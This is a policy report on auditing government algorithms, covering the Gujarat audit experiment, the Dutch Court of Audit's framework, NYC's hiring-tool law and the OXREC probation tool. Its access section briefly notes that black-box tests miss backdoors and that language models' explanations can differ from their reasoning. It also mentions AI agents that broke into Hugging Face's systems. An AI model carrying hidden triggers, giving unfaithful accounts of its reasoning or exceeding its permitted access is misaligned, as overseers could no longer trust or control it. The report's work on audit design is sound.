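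But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all said the audit reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the area, cost about 40,000. According to a longer report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), many auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not report accurately at a profit. That supports Lam and colleagues' account of what happens to strict auditors.

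The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that needed an audit from a private firm. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved a randomly chosen 49.2% of them to a new system, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
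3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later. The paper calls these visits backchecks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups.

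Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate air pollution, and that 73% had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. If the plants had been aiming to comply by a small margin, the colleges would have found the same cluster, so the researchers concluded that auditors were inventing figures.

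Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings within the limits, while auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The new system cut that excess by 23 points, or about 80%. It also removed about 70% of the gap between the pollution levels auditors reported and those the colleges measured. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the new system reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

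Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For organic waste in water, the longer report gives an average concentration of about 150 milligrams per litre in the new system and 300 in the old. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the overall difference, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. The effect on air pollution alone was not statistically significant.

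Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 points, which could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limit.

### What the experiment can and cannot separate

Every plant in the new system got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Raji and colleagues cite it as evidence that audits are more accurate when they are paid for from a common pool, but the pool was introduced along with random assignment of auditors, a higher fee and backchecks.

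The design does rule out one explanation, that the new system simply attracted more honest firms. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Across the two years, firms that worked under both were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants in the new system, where the plant was no longer their customer, than at plants in the old one.

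The timing suggests that accuracy pay may have affected reporting. Reported pollution in the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. But the researchers did not assign accuracy pay at random, so the estimate assumes that nothing else changed at that moment.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without backchecks, an auditor could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. Without random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. If the fee is too low, even a randomly assigned auditor can't afford to take the measurements. A government that copied only the cheapest part could not count on the same results.

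More frequent state inspections did not have the same effect. In a parallel experiment, the regulator's teams inspected some plants about three times a year instead of 1.4. These plants received more than twice as many citations, but their pollution did not fall significantly in the longer report's preliminary results. The researchers suggest that a citation was still several steps away from a costly penalty.

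### From pollution to algorithms

An algorithm auditor who depends on the auditee for future work faces the same temptation as a pollution auditor. The remedies need more adjustment.

Backchecks should work better on software than on emissions, which vary from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different measurements. A second auditor who runs the same claims through the same version of the benefits model should get identical scores, and any difference needs an explanation. A large language model can give different answers to the same input, so the second auditor would have to compare averages over many runs. For either kind of model, the second auditor should also draw a new sample of cases, because reusing the first auditor's sample would repeat any bias in how it was chosen.

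Accuracy pay is harder to transfer. Pollution has legal limits and standard methods of measurement, so Duflo and colleagues could give each auditor a score. For each pollutant, they took the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck and divided it by the standard deviation of the backchecks. They averaged the results for water and for air separately, and then took the mean of the two:

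Δ = (Δwater + Δair) / 2

A score of 0 meant that the auditor's readings matched the backchecks on average. A government could score an auditor's false-alarm figures this way, but not the auditor's judgement on whether the agency may lawfully use nationality as a data field. If pay depended only on what the government can score, auditors might neglect the rest. Because opposite errors cancel out in an average, an auditor who understated false alarms for one nationality and overstated them for another could also get a perfect score. A scheme for algorithms would therefore have to score each group separately.

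Random assignment requires several auditors who can do the same job. Forty-two audit firms were active in the first year of the Gujarat experiment, but a government might find only a handful that can examine a face-matching system, some of which have worked for the system's supplier. The government would have to exclude those firms and choose at random among the rest. Duflo and colleagues add that assignments longer than a year may be preferable where auditors need time to learn how a client works. Auditors of a complicated algorithm would need that time.

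Accurate reports also need to be backed by consequences. The dirtiest plants risked penalties, but a benefits agency that expects none could read an accurate report and change nothing.

### Proposals from financial auditing

Companies still hire their own financial auditors, but that choice is now subject to controls. The United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the energy company Enron had overstated its profits by $1.5 billion. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned consulting fees from the company and was afraid of losing a lucrative client. The board decides who may audit listed companies, investigates auditors and fines them. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors subject to the board's inspections did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, who typically worked for foreign companies.

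They propose a similar board for AI audits, either within a public agency or as a separate public-interest body. It would set the scope and standards of audits and discipline auditors who break the rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends the same for audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI. Its proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. For public algorithms, that approval should not come from a ministry whose agencies are under audit.

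An oversight board could also ban auditors from selling other services to the bodies they audit. The evidence mostly supports this. Financial auditors did lower-quality work for clients who seemed willing to buy other services later, and emissions testing stations with more to sell were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. But a study of expert reports for takeover targets found no effect on quality. However, some audit firms use consulting income to make up for low audit fees, and Gujarat's reputable auditors moved into consulting because auditing did not pay. If firms have to give up consulting, audit fees will need to be high enough to cover careful work.

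Rotation has weaker support. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supply-chain audits found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But another study found few benefits when accounting firms replaced the partner in charge of an audit, apart from more corrections to past accounts in the first two years. Those corrections suggest that new partners notice old mistakes, although they also lack their predecessors' knowledge of the client. Gujarat's original scheme limited a firm to three consecutive years at a plant, yet false reports were common. Rotation does not prevent opinion shopping if the client picks the next auditor.

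Finally, Raji and colleagues propose that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay. Either would be a large change. They surveyed ten schemes for third-party audits, mostly American, in fields from organic food to nursing homes. In all six that used private auditors, the auditee selected and paid them. Regulators chose the auditors only when they were public employees.

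There is little newer evidence on who should pay. Brundage and colleagues list insurers, pools run by regulators, large customers and industry levies as possible sources of money, but recommend none because few studies have tested them. They favour closer study of insurers, who have a financial interest in measuring risk accurately. That interest would be weaker for many public algorithms, since an insurer may lose nothing when an agency wrongly delays a benefit payment.

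Brundage and colleagues also point out that AI companies can put pressure on assessors without paying them. Because companies take part voluntarily, an assessor may hold back an awkward finding for fear of losing access to the next model. Paying auditors from a central fund would not remove that fear unless they also had a right to see the system.

### Four arrangements for government

A government can combine these elements in several ways.

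| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax-funded audit institution | The law gives the institution the job, and it decides what to audit | Taxpayers | It can examine only a few algorithms each year |
| Regulator assigns a firm | The regulator, by lot | Agencies and suppliers, through a levy | It needs enough qualified firms, and money for repeat checks |
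| Agency hires a firm | The agency | The agency | The agency wants its own choice of system to look good |
| Supplier hires a firm | The supplier | The supplier, which can raise its prices to recover the cost | The supplier can shop for an opinion and limit the scope |

A supreme audit institution does not risk losing a client, but like other public bodies, it has few specialists. A 2022 US bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, provided for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, because the agency lacked the staff to oversee algorithms. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of the most advanced AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, employs more than 100 of them and has £66 million a year, more than most national audit offices could spend on one subject. Auditing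 a benefits model takes less specialised statistical skills, but those also cost money. Independent public bodies can also miss something important. Until 2019, the US standards institute NIST did not measure differences between demographic groups in its regular face recognition test.

Having a regulator assign auditors would bring in private staff without making the auditee their customer. The Gujarat researchers estimated that proper audits cost about $400 more per plant per year and that backchecks cost $180, about a fifth of the auditor's fee. They tentatively estimated total costs, including pollution control, at $1,300 per plant and benefits at $7,300. Algorithm audits will have different costs, and nobody has made a comparable estimate of their benefits.

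Gujarat adopted the reform in 2015. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, software now assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither the regulator nor the auditor has any say in who audits which plant, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also require checks on the auditors' work.

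India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also provide for random assignment of auditors and bar them from projects on which they have consulted, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. The government presented private auditors as a way to make up for regulators' shortages of staff and infrastructure, Outlook Business reports. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that India still needs a pooled fee so that the audited body does not pay the auditor directly. In late December 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change was still selecting the agency to register and monitor the auditors.

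One of the Indian rules would be dangerous if applied to public algorithms. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* explains that if an auditor and a government officer disagree, the officer's report prevails, subject to written reasons and senior approval. For a private factory, this lets the state overrule a company's auditor, but for a government benefits model it would let the government overrule findings about itself.

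An agency that hires its own audit firm can get answers quickly and use them to question its supplier. But the arrangement gives parliament little protection, because the agency chooses the firm and can decline to rehire it. If the contract goes to the lowest bidder, the price may also fall below the cost of a careful audit, as it did in Gujarat.

An audit that the supplier commissions costs the government least at the outset, and a single report can serve every agency that buys the product. But Raji and colleagues warn that a third-party audit may be no different in practice from a self-assessment when the auditee chooses the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences. Agencies should treat such a report as evidence from the supplier and check it as they would the supplier's other claims.

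A supreme audit institution could get more algorithms audited by assigning firms to do the audits and checking a sample of their work. Suppose a country has 200 high-risk public algorithms and wants each audited every two years, which means 100 audits a year. If the institution has staff for ten full audits a year, it would need 20 years to audit all 200 itself. Assigned firms could do the 100 annual audits while the institution repeated the main tests in 20 of them. If each repeat took a quarter as much work as a full audit, the institution could still do five full audits of its own each year. The firms must not know in advance which 20 audits the institution will check.

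## How systems enter the audit and against what they are judged

A plan to audit every high-risk public algorithm needs a list of those algorithms, and the agencies that use them usually write it. If a benefits agency leaves its fraud model off the list, or enters it as a minor office tool, the auditor general will probably not examine it. Officials may omit a system by accident because they don't know that a product they bought contains a model, or because they think the rules apply only to software the agency built itself.

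### Lists that agencies write themselves

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations about their use of AI. They reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. The police had the most systems in use, with 23, followed by the Employee Insurance Agency with 10. Only 5% of the 433 systems, about 22, appeared in the public Algorithm Register. Some gaps are unsurprising, because 167 of the systems were experiments and the organisations had stopped using another 141. But even if all the registered systems were among the remaining 125, more than four fifths of those 125 would be missing from the register.

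The organisations had not weighed the risks against the benefits for more than half of their systems. For 35% of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system met expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal in advance. These figures come from the organisations' own answers, so the court's count would miss any system that an organisation had forgotten or did not regard as AI.

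US federal agencies have to keep inventories of their AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines the inventory of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the national tax agency, and counts 126 active uses in June 2025, up from 10 in August 2022. The IRS did not have to publish 65 of them because they were either too sensitive or exempt as research and development. Over a quarter of the entries did not explain how the use would benefit the agency.

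Some uses were missing from the inventory. The IRS pays ID.me to verify taxpayers' identities, partly with biometric technology, and officials told GAO they had not known that the service used AI. The criminal investigation unit had left out several tools that gather information online to build cases. Its officials said the government's rules had been unclear about commercial products, and that listing the tools might have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO responded to the second concern by saying that the unit could describe such tools in general terms in the main inventory and keep a detailed list separately.

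A single entry can also hide several uses. The IRS used a model to help select tax returns for research audits, and two other units later began using it to choose returns by their risk of non-compliance. The IRS listed all three uses as one because their goals were similar. GAO disagreed because each new use can affect different taxpayers and bring its own risks. An auditor who read only the assessment of the research project would learn little about how the model affects people in the other two programmes.

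Auditors can check an inventory of AI systems against contracts. When GAO asked, the IRS had not examined thousands of contracting documents for AI. Keyword searches can miss systems because contracts often describe the result an agency wants rather than the technology that will produce it. GAO suggested that the IRS choose search terms with its AI specialists and use contract software it already had. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, but it had suspended its quality reviews of inventory entries in early 2025 after staff cuts. A supreme audit institution could run such searches across the whole government instead of waiting for each agency to do so. It would also need to look for simple formulas, which an inventory limited to AI leaves out.

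New York City has similar gaps. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that, three years after a critical audit by the State Comptroller, the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and relied on agencies to report their own. Some risk assessments were voluntary. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability was due by June 2026, but by August the city had announced little beyond six budgeted positions.

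### Who decides that a system is high-risk

Auditors choose systems by risk, and the auditee often supplies the rating. Dutch government organisations rated most of their AI systems as "minimal risk", and the Netherlands Court of Audit concluded that they had an incentive to choose a low rating. A lower rating means less work under the EU AI Act. The court pointed out that even minimal-risk systems can violate privacy or put people at an unfair disadvantage.

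The AI Act lets providers make part of this judgement themselves. Under Article 6, as the EU adopted it in 2024, a system with a use listed in Annex III does not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
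- It detects patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The provider must document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request. A system that profiles people, by using personal data to evaluate them automatically, is always high-risk. The benefits model profiles claimants, so its supplier could not use the exemption. But the supplier of a tool that summarises claimants' letters could argue that the tool only prepares for an official's assessment, even though a summary that omits a claimant's illness could decide the case.

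Article 49 of the 2024 text requires providers to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, along with systems they have judged exempt. Public bodies must register their use of high-risk systems. The entries for exempt systems are particularly useful to auditors because they list judgements to check. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, so a court of audit might have to ask the police for a list. Auditors cannot rely on the database until the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

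The US government presumes that certain uses of AI are "high-impact", but agency officials can decide that a particular system is not. Under the IRS's policy, such decisions go to a senior official who can overrule them. This is a better check than leaving the rating to the people running the project, although the reviewer works for the same agency.

A correct rating does not guarantee that anyone assesses the system. In September 2026, the inspector general who oversees the IRS reported on how the agency manages AI risks. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the agency had hundreds of AI uses and had not yet assessed the risks of some. According to Bracken (2026), in *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*, the agency promised to complete impact assessments by November 2026 for high-impact systems it was already using.

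The inspector general also looked for records of data testing in five cases and found them in only one. Managers said that staff had checked the data but had not prioritised documenting or standardising the checks. Five cases are too few to estimate a rate for the whole agency, but they show why records matter, since an auditor cannot confirm that a check took place without them.

Auditors can test an agency's ratings by drawing a random sample of the systems it calls low-risk. Suppose a government rates 150 algorithms as low-risk and 15 of those ratings are wrong. A random sample of 20 would have about a 90% chance of including at least one of the 15. Agencies that know about the sampling also have less to gain from understating a system's risk.

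### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 shows what can happen when organisations decide for themselves whether their tools must be audited. The law covers automated tools for hiring and promotion, and has applied to private employers and city agencies since July 2023. It does not cover systems that score benefit claims or guide police patrols. An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

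The tests centre on the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. As a rule of thumb, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

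In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The study cannot establish that employers without a published audit broke the law, although PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* treats only the 18 as compliant. The law applies only when a tool plays the predominant role in a decision. The law firm Fisher Phillips explains that employers can properly regard themselves as outside the law if they make sure that human managers play that role. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has decided that its tool is out of scope.

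The published audits may also be unusually favourable. In most of them, the tool met the 0.8 threshold, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, whereas other research suggested that many hiring tools do not. Wright and colleagues inferred that employers were more likely to publish good results than bad ones. A bad result could help a rejected candidate sue, so a lawyer might advise an employer that ignoring the law is less risky than publishing the audit.

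The city's enforcement did little to change that calculation. In December 2025, the State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, while the city's enforcement department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular difficulty when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reproduced by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

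A law on public algorithms with the same scope would exempt many of the systems that matter most. The benefits agency's model determines which claimants face an investigation and perhaps a delayed payment, but the agency could say that its investigators make every decision and that the model only suggests whom to investigate. The law should therefore cover algorithms that support decisions as well as those that make them. It should also require every agency to submit a signed statement, because an auditor can check a false statement more easily than a failure to report. An agency with no such algorithm would have to say so, and one claiming an exemption would have to give reasons.

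### The Dutch framework and its first nine algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit developed a framework for auditing algorithms in 2021, when the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements of its own. The framework covers four themes, shown here with the main criteria from a recent audit and an example for the benefits model.

| Theme | Main criteria | Question about the benefits model |
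|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Purpose, quality and performance targets, weighing of risks, maintenance and replacement, monitoring | Did the agency set a limit on false alarms before launch? |
| Data and model | Performance in line with the purpose, explainability, performance criteria, data quality, updates when the rules change | Can an official explain why the model flagged a claim? |
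| Privacy | Clear responsibilities, data protection assessment, test for discrimination, information for the people affected | Do claimants know that a model scores them? |
| IT management | Access rights, logging and monitoring, control of changes, back-up and recovery | Who can change the threshold, and would a log show it? |

For each risk, the auditors examine what the organisation does to limit it and rate the risk that remains as high, medium or low. They can mark a criterion as not applicable, so the same framework works for a simple formula and a complex model.

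The Netherlands Court of Audit first applied the framework to nine algorithms in nine organisations. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) found that three of the nine met all the basic requirements. One of these assesses whether drivers are medically fit, another matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, and the third checks benefit payments.

Three of the other algorithms, used by the police, the migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data, failed on several counts. The migration directorate and the identity office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm judged the quality of passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination. The organisations that pay housing benefit, state pensions and business support fell short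 on general IT controls. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

The court deliberately chose algorithms with a high risk or a large effect on people, and it also wanted a mix of policy fields and types, so the result does not mean that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms are deficient. The failures also differ in what they show. The police had not checked their Criminality Anticipation System, which forecasts where and when incidents are likely, for bias. This is a serious omission, but it does not show that the forecasts were biased. A pass mainly shows that an organisation has sound controls. The audit might still miss mistakes in a formula, such as those in OXREC, the Dutch probation service's tool for predicting reoffending.

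The minister responsible for digitisation promised immediate action. The court called the responses of the police and the migration service worrying because they seemed to conflict with the minister's intentions. It also warned that switching off an algorithm has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using one to assess applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

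### The police system iTrechter

The court, whose Dutch name is the Algemene Rekenkamer, returned to the police in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025* (May 2026). The report covers iTrechter, a system that searches sensor data for signs of crime. Cameras on motorways read the number plate of every passing vehicle, and iTrechter compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour. A match produces a "hit", and officers use their own experience to decide whether to act on it. They must also observe other suspicious behaviour before they can use police powers.

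The auditors checked 48 risks in how a motorway police team uses iTrechter, and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. Before the police can use a profile, they must explain its purpose and why it is needed, and a public prosecutor must approve it. No profile may run for more than a year. The team and the people who build the profiles discuss them often and correct mistakes quickly.

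But the police had not carried out the data protection assessment that the law requires for processing personal data on this scale. For some profiles, they had not adequately explained why they needed the data. Their procedure did not address indirect discrimination, which can occur when a profile describes behaviour that is more common in one group. The software was out of date and could fail beyond repair, and the police had been planning for five years to replace it.

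The police also kept no record of what happened after hits on the motorway profiles this team used, so nobody could calculate how many hits officers followed up or how many of those stops uncovered a crime. The benefits agency at least knows that 300 of its 2,000 flagged claims were fraudulent. Without an equivalent figure from the police, the auditors could not determine whether stops based on hits uncovered crime more often than random stops.

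The missing records also weaken protection against discrimination. The police told the auditors that they adjust a profile if they notice that it produces unjustified hits on a particular group. Without recorded outcomes, they have to rely on officers' impressions, and an officer who stops a few cars a day is unlikely to see a pattern that would be obvious in a year of data. This gap undermines the audit's generally favourable result, because several other controls depend on someone knowing when the system goes wrong. A simple count of well-controlled risks would miss this, since it would give the gap the same weight as a missing back-up.

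### Who should set the criteria

An agency judged against its own criteria and goals can avoid failing by leaving out difficult criteria or setting no goals. The Dutch court wrote its own framework but consulted many government organisations. Consultation can make criteria workable and tells agencies in advance what will be expected of them, but it also lets them argue for leniency. Six of the nine algorithms still failed, so consultation did not make the test easy to pass.

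A legislature should set in law how large a difference between groups is acceptable, because auditors have no mandate to make that choice for society. The law should also specify which groups an agency must compare, which data it may not use and what could justify a difference. Auditors have the expertise to turn these rules into tests. Agencies should be able to comment on the tests but not veto them. People subject to the agency's decisions should also be able to comment, because they know about harms that the agency may not measure, such as a month without money for rent.

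Where the law gives no threshold, the auditor should publish one, with reasons, before seeing any results. Otherwise the agency can argue afterwards that a 20% difference is small, and the auditor can be tempted to choose a threshold that produces a striking finding.

### When the checklist becomes the target

Fixed criteria make audits comparable and prevent auditors from quietly dropping awkward questions, but they also let an agency see what it can neglect. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

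The audits required by Local Law 144 cover only race and sex, so a tool could reject nearly every applicant over 60 and still get a good report. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the groups covered, the impact ratios and the reliability of the data among the law's problem areas. Their firm makes software for these audits, so they have both practical experience of the law and a commercial interest in it. The law prescribes the statistic to report, but as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, the rules largely leave it to the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

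A perfect ratio can hide a problem. Suppose 80,000 of the 100,000 benefit claims come from people of nationality A and 20,000 from people of nationality B, and the model flags 2% of each group.

| | Nationality A | Nationality B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 80,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged | 1,600 | 400 |
| Fraud found | 280 | 20 |
| Share of flags that were correct | 17.5% | 5% |

The two groups have equal flag rates, so the ratio is 1. But a flag on a claimant of nationality B is much weaker evidence of fraud, and 19 out of 20 investigations in that group concern honest people. An agency that had to report only the ratio would have no reason to find out why its flags are less reliable for that group.

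Criteria that require only documents are even easier to satisfy. The Dutch police could write the missing data protection assessment without changing any of their motorway stops. Recording the outcome of every hit would take more effort and might embarrass them, but it would show whether the profiles work and whom they affect. Auditors should give such evidence more weight than paperwork.

INTOSAI expects auditors to share their criteria, but an auditor can publish the requirements and still keep the sample of cases and some of the tests unannounced. Part of each audit should also cover risks that are not on the list, and complaints from the people affected are a good way to find them. People need somewhere to send those complaints, which New York City still lacked for its AI systems when the State Comptroller reviewed them in 2026.

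## What auditors can learn from outputs, code and model internals

An auditor with clear criteria still needs enough access to test a system against them. The benefits agency could let the auditor general submit invented claims and read the scores, hand over the model's code, or open its files on how the supplier built the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that submitting inputs and reading outputs is not enough. The paper is mainly about the most advanced AI systems, whose developers had given outside auditors little more than this kind of access. Many public algorithms are far simpler, so the argument needs to be checked against a real public algorithm.

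### Black-box access

With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. For the benefits model, the auditor could submit the same claim twice, changing only the claimant's nationality, and see whether the score changes. They could also run thousands of claims through the model and compare how often it flags each group.

In black-box testing, the auditor sees only the system's outputs, and so learns only how it responds to the inputs they chose. If a fault affects one claim in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random claims has about a 90% chance of missing it. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box tests are unreliable for finding failures that ordinary test cases don't trigger, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

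Black-box access also prevents the auditor from examining the parts of a system separately. Suppose the benefits model gives claimants of one nationality higher scores, and a separate rule lowers those scores before investigators see them. Queries would show equal treatment until someone removed the rule.

A good result can also mislead. Casper and colleagues point out that a system can pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while its reasoning is still biased, and that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases alone. Asking a language model to explain its decision doesn't help much, because the explanation often differs from how the model reached the decision.

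In 2021, while lobbying on a draft of the EU AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

### White-box access

With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the system's workings, including its code, its parameters (the numbers that determine how much each input counts) and the intermediate values it calculates. Casper and colleagues class source code as background information, which makes sense for a neural network because its behaviour depends mostly on its parameters. For a simple scoring formula, however, the code contains the whole system, and an auditor can compare it line by line with the specification.

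Nobody can understand a large neural network by reading its parameters, so auditors need other methods. They can calculate gradients, which measure how a small change to an input would change the output, and use them to search for inputs that make the system fail. They can look for intermediate values that track a claimant's nationality even though the model is never given that information. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, to find out whether it has harmful abilities that its safeguards normally suppress.

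Some arrangements fall in between. Grey-box access gives the auditor part of the internal information, such as the probability a language model assigns to each possible next word. For suppliers who fear theft, Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the system but cannot copy its parameters.

Even with unrestricted white-box access, there is much that auditors cannot learn. For example, the code of the benefits model does not show whether the past investigations it was based on were fair, or whether investigators ever disagree with its scores.

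### Contextual access

Contextual access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, covers what surrounds the system, such as training data, design documents, logs, contracts and staff. It lets an auditor trace a fault to the decision that caused it. If investigators used to examine one nationality more often than others, the benefits model's training files would contain more detected fraud for that nationality, even if its true fraud rate were no higher. To recognise this problem, the auditor needs the files and someone who remembers how investigators chose their cases.

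Records of outcomes are also contextual evidence. The Dutch police had no such records for iTrechter's motorway hits. An auditor who can only query the benefits model can count how many claimants of each nationality it flags, but cannot tell without outcome records how many of the flagged claimants were honest.

Documents describe the system their authors meant to build, so auditors need to be able to check them against the actual system. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an investigation that lacked this check. After AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating. They could not query the main model involved, and they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance.

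### OXREC's swapped formulas

The Dutch probation service, which consists of three organisations, advises prosecutors and courts on suspects and offenders. From 2018, it used OXREC (Oxford Risk of Recidivism) to estimate how likely a person was to reoffend, about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. A probation officer entered 13 characteristics, including age, sex, income, drug misuse and previous violent offences. The tool added or subtracted a number for each and converted the total into a probability of reoffending within one or two years. For reoffending of any kind, a probability below 30% counted as low risk, 30% to 50% as medium and anything higher as high. The software automatically put the percentage and the category into the officer's report.

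In February 2026, the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), which found that the service had never used OXREC correctly. The inspectors compared the source code and the functional design with the published research on the tool, and found three faults in the software:

1. It applied the formula for prisoners to people outside prison, and the other way round. This made the estimated risk too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
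2. It treated prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners.
3. When predicting reoffending of any kind, it added 0.512 for drug misuse instead of the published 0.571, which made the risk for people who misused drugs too low.

The records of past software versions showed that all three faults dated from the launch in 2018.

The service had also dropped two of the tool's original 15 characteristics. It left out migration background to avoid discriminating by ethnicity, and gave everyone 30.75% of the number the tool adds for a migration background, because 30.75% of the prisoners in the original research had one. It left out severe mental illness, such as psychosis, because it lacked the data. The software therefore treated everyone as free of such illness and underestimated the risk for people who had it. The inspectorate explains that such shortcuts can work for estimating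 a population's average risk but produce errors for individuals. The correct method is to retrain the model without the missing characteristics, so that its other numbers adjust.

To measure the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, about 2.9 million in all. They calculated the risk for each one twice, first the way the developers intended and then the way the service's software did it.

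| Category given by the service's software | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For reoffending of any kind, the software underestimated the risk in 75% of combinations, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it overestimated, it did so by an average of 6.2 points. Some errors in both directions exceeded 15 points.

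The widely reported figure of 21% comes from the first column and measures how often the software departed from the intended calculation. Dutch News' *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", but the inspectors did not compare predictions with what people later did. They also counted each combination once, however rare it is in practice, so the share of real people in the wrong category could be higher or lower. Part of the difference comes from omitting migration background, which the intended calculation includes but the service could not lawfully have used.

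The service could produce a better figure by rerunning its cases through corrected software, using the data it has collected since 2018. This would show how many people it placed in the wrong category and who they were.

### Old data, an early warning and a late pause

OXREC would have had problems even with correct software. Researchers at the University of Oxford built the tool in 2016 from data on 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch service applied it to prisoners, convicted people who were not in prison, and suspects who had not yet been convicted.

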